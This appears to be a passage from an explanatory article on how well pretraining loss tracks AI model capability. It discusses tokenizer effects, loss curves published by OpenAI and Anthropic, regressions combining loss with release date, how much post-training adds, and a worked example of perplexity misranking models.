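The blog also mentions a change in tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and OpenAI introduced another with GPT-4o. Taylor and McCoy explain in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that different tokenizers produce systematic differences in perplexity. If the old tokenizer divides a piece of code into 1,000 tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token adds up to 910. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 950 tokens, a new model that predicted it equally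 well would have the same total loss, but its loss per token would be about 0.96.

GPT-4o's reported loss is about 0.904, less than 1% lower than GPT-4's. If OpenAI didn't correct for the tokenizer, and if the 5% in this example were right, the real improvement would be nearly 6%. Loss would then have fallen faster before 2026 than the chart suggests, and the acceleration would be smaller than sevenfold. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't explain a steep fall that began two years later.

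METR's first line also averages over uneven progress. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, from 2022, and GPT-4, from March 2023. At the line's slope of 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. Yet according to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 almost three years later. The record looks more like an early drop, a long plateau with one dip for GPT-4.5, and another drop than like a slow decline that suddenly sped up. This fits gw's account of a stall and a recovery, and it means that the ratio of seven depends heavily on summarising the early years with a single slope.

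Ord's other criticism is that OpenAI measures loss on code. Developers have emphasized code more in recent training, so newer models might predict code much better without having improved as much elsewhere. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence against this. Ivanov took the pretrained models behind 19 public reasoning models and measured their loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, correcting for differences in tokenizer. The three measurements correlated strongly, and his main result was the same whichever he used.

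That is reassuring about loss on code in general, but it doesn't show what happened at OpenAI, which might have changed its training data mix more than the developers of those 19 models did. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better. OpenAI could answer the criticism by publishing the same models' losses on several kinds of text.

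### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. Its values can't be compared with those on OpenAI's curve, because each company measures loss on its own data, but loss falls over time in both. Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything the model later gains from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems or writing working code.

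Faisal gives the figures from Kaplan's post. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

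GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without reasoning at length first. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. A forecaster who extended that relationship to o3 would have predicted a score of about 128, which is 21 points too low, even if they knew o3's loss to three decimal places. They would also have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, although o3 scored well ahead of it.

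Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and according to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. So OpenAI, which proposed the measure, accepts that perplexity doesn't capture one of the largest sources of recent progress.

Ivanov fitted a formula to 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. It predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and the loss of its pretrained base. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best public reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that improvement came from something other than lower loss.

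The formula, which combines loss and date, accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov fitted it to models that already existed, so the close fit is limited evidence that it can forecast new ones. The date stands in for every other improvement, such as better post-training or longer reasoning, and it works only while those improvements arrive at a steady rate. They didn't at OpenAI, where o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o despite having almost the same loss and coming out less than a year later. Ivanov is also unsure whether his result applies to the leading companies' private models.

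The speed-ups in loss and ability don't match in date either. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a late 2026 comment on the page *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. But OpenAI's loss was still on its plateau in 2024 and started to fall quickly only in February 2026, so anyone tracking loss alone would have missed the first acceleration in ability.

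The one measure of progress that showed no acceleration was based on the WeirdML programming test. Epoch AI notes that the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. This suggests that post-training adds most where developers concentrate it, so a forecaster needs to know developers' priorities as well as the pretraining loss.

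### How much post-training can add

Models built from the same pretrained model with different post-training can get very different scores, even though they share the same pretraining compute and loss. Zhang and colleagues compared their boundary, the score that only 2% of post-trained models should exceed, with the scores of pretrained models that had no further training. The gap shows how much the best post-training adds.

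Pretrained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies heavily on knowledge. They were far below it on difficult mathematics problems and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. Pretraining therefore determines most of what a model knows, while its scores in mathematics and in following instructions depend much more on what developers do afterwards. Pretraining loss should predict scores on knowledge tests better than scores on tests of mathematics or following instructions.

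The researchers also found that models pretrained with more compute often scored lower than ones pretrained with less, while the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. They conclude that compute is a better guide to a model's potential than its score right after pretraining. Part of this contrast is expected, because each of the best post-training scores is picked from many models, which reduces the effect of bad luck, while each pretrained model contributes a single score.

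The boundary gives developers an idea of what a model trained with a given amount of compute could achieve with the best current methods. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it is 83% on IFEval. It doesn't predict how far below the boundary a particular model will fall, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the whole boundary. They would detect that change when too many new models exceeded the boundary, which could happen only after those models had been built.

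### What loss is still good for

Ben Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with METR's own tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn that abilities are getting harder to measure. Loss needs no new questions, because the same file of private code can be used to compare a model from 2022 with one from 2026. It can also still fall further, though nobody knows exactly how low it can go.

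Lower loss also tends to come with greater ability. Kaplan says that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Raschka finds it fascinating how well a measure of next-token prediction still tracks the performance people perceive. GPT-4.5 had lower loss and greater capability than GPT-4o. An unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 also improved on both measures. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a large drop in the model's loss and a capability score well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

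Even for pretrained models the connection isn't guaranteed. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that choosing the model with the lowest perplexity won't always select the most accurate one, because perplexity also depends on confidence. Take two models that each predict ten tokens:

| | Tokens ranked first correctly | Probability of the true token when right | Probability of the true token when wrong | Loss |
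|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold model | 8 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 1.42 |
| Cautious model | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.79 |

The cautious model has a much lower loss but makes twice as many mistakes. Differences this extreme are unlikely between two well-trained models from the same company. But a developer can also raise a model's loss without making it meaningfully less capable. Ivanov's example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity and could still be arbitrarily capable.

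In Kaplan's summary, reported by Faisal, a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. The OpenAI figures fit this description. GPT-4o's score of 127 is roughly what a loss of 0.904 brought without reasoning training, and o1 and o3 show how much higher a model with the same loss can score. Knowing the minimum helps a company decide whether a large training run will be worth the money. A company that wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs to know the maximum, so it also has to predict the effects of post-training.
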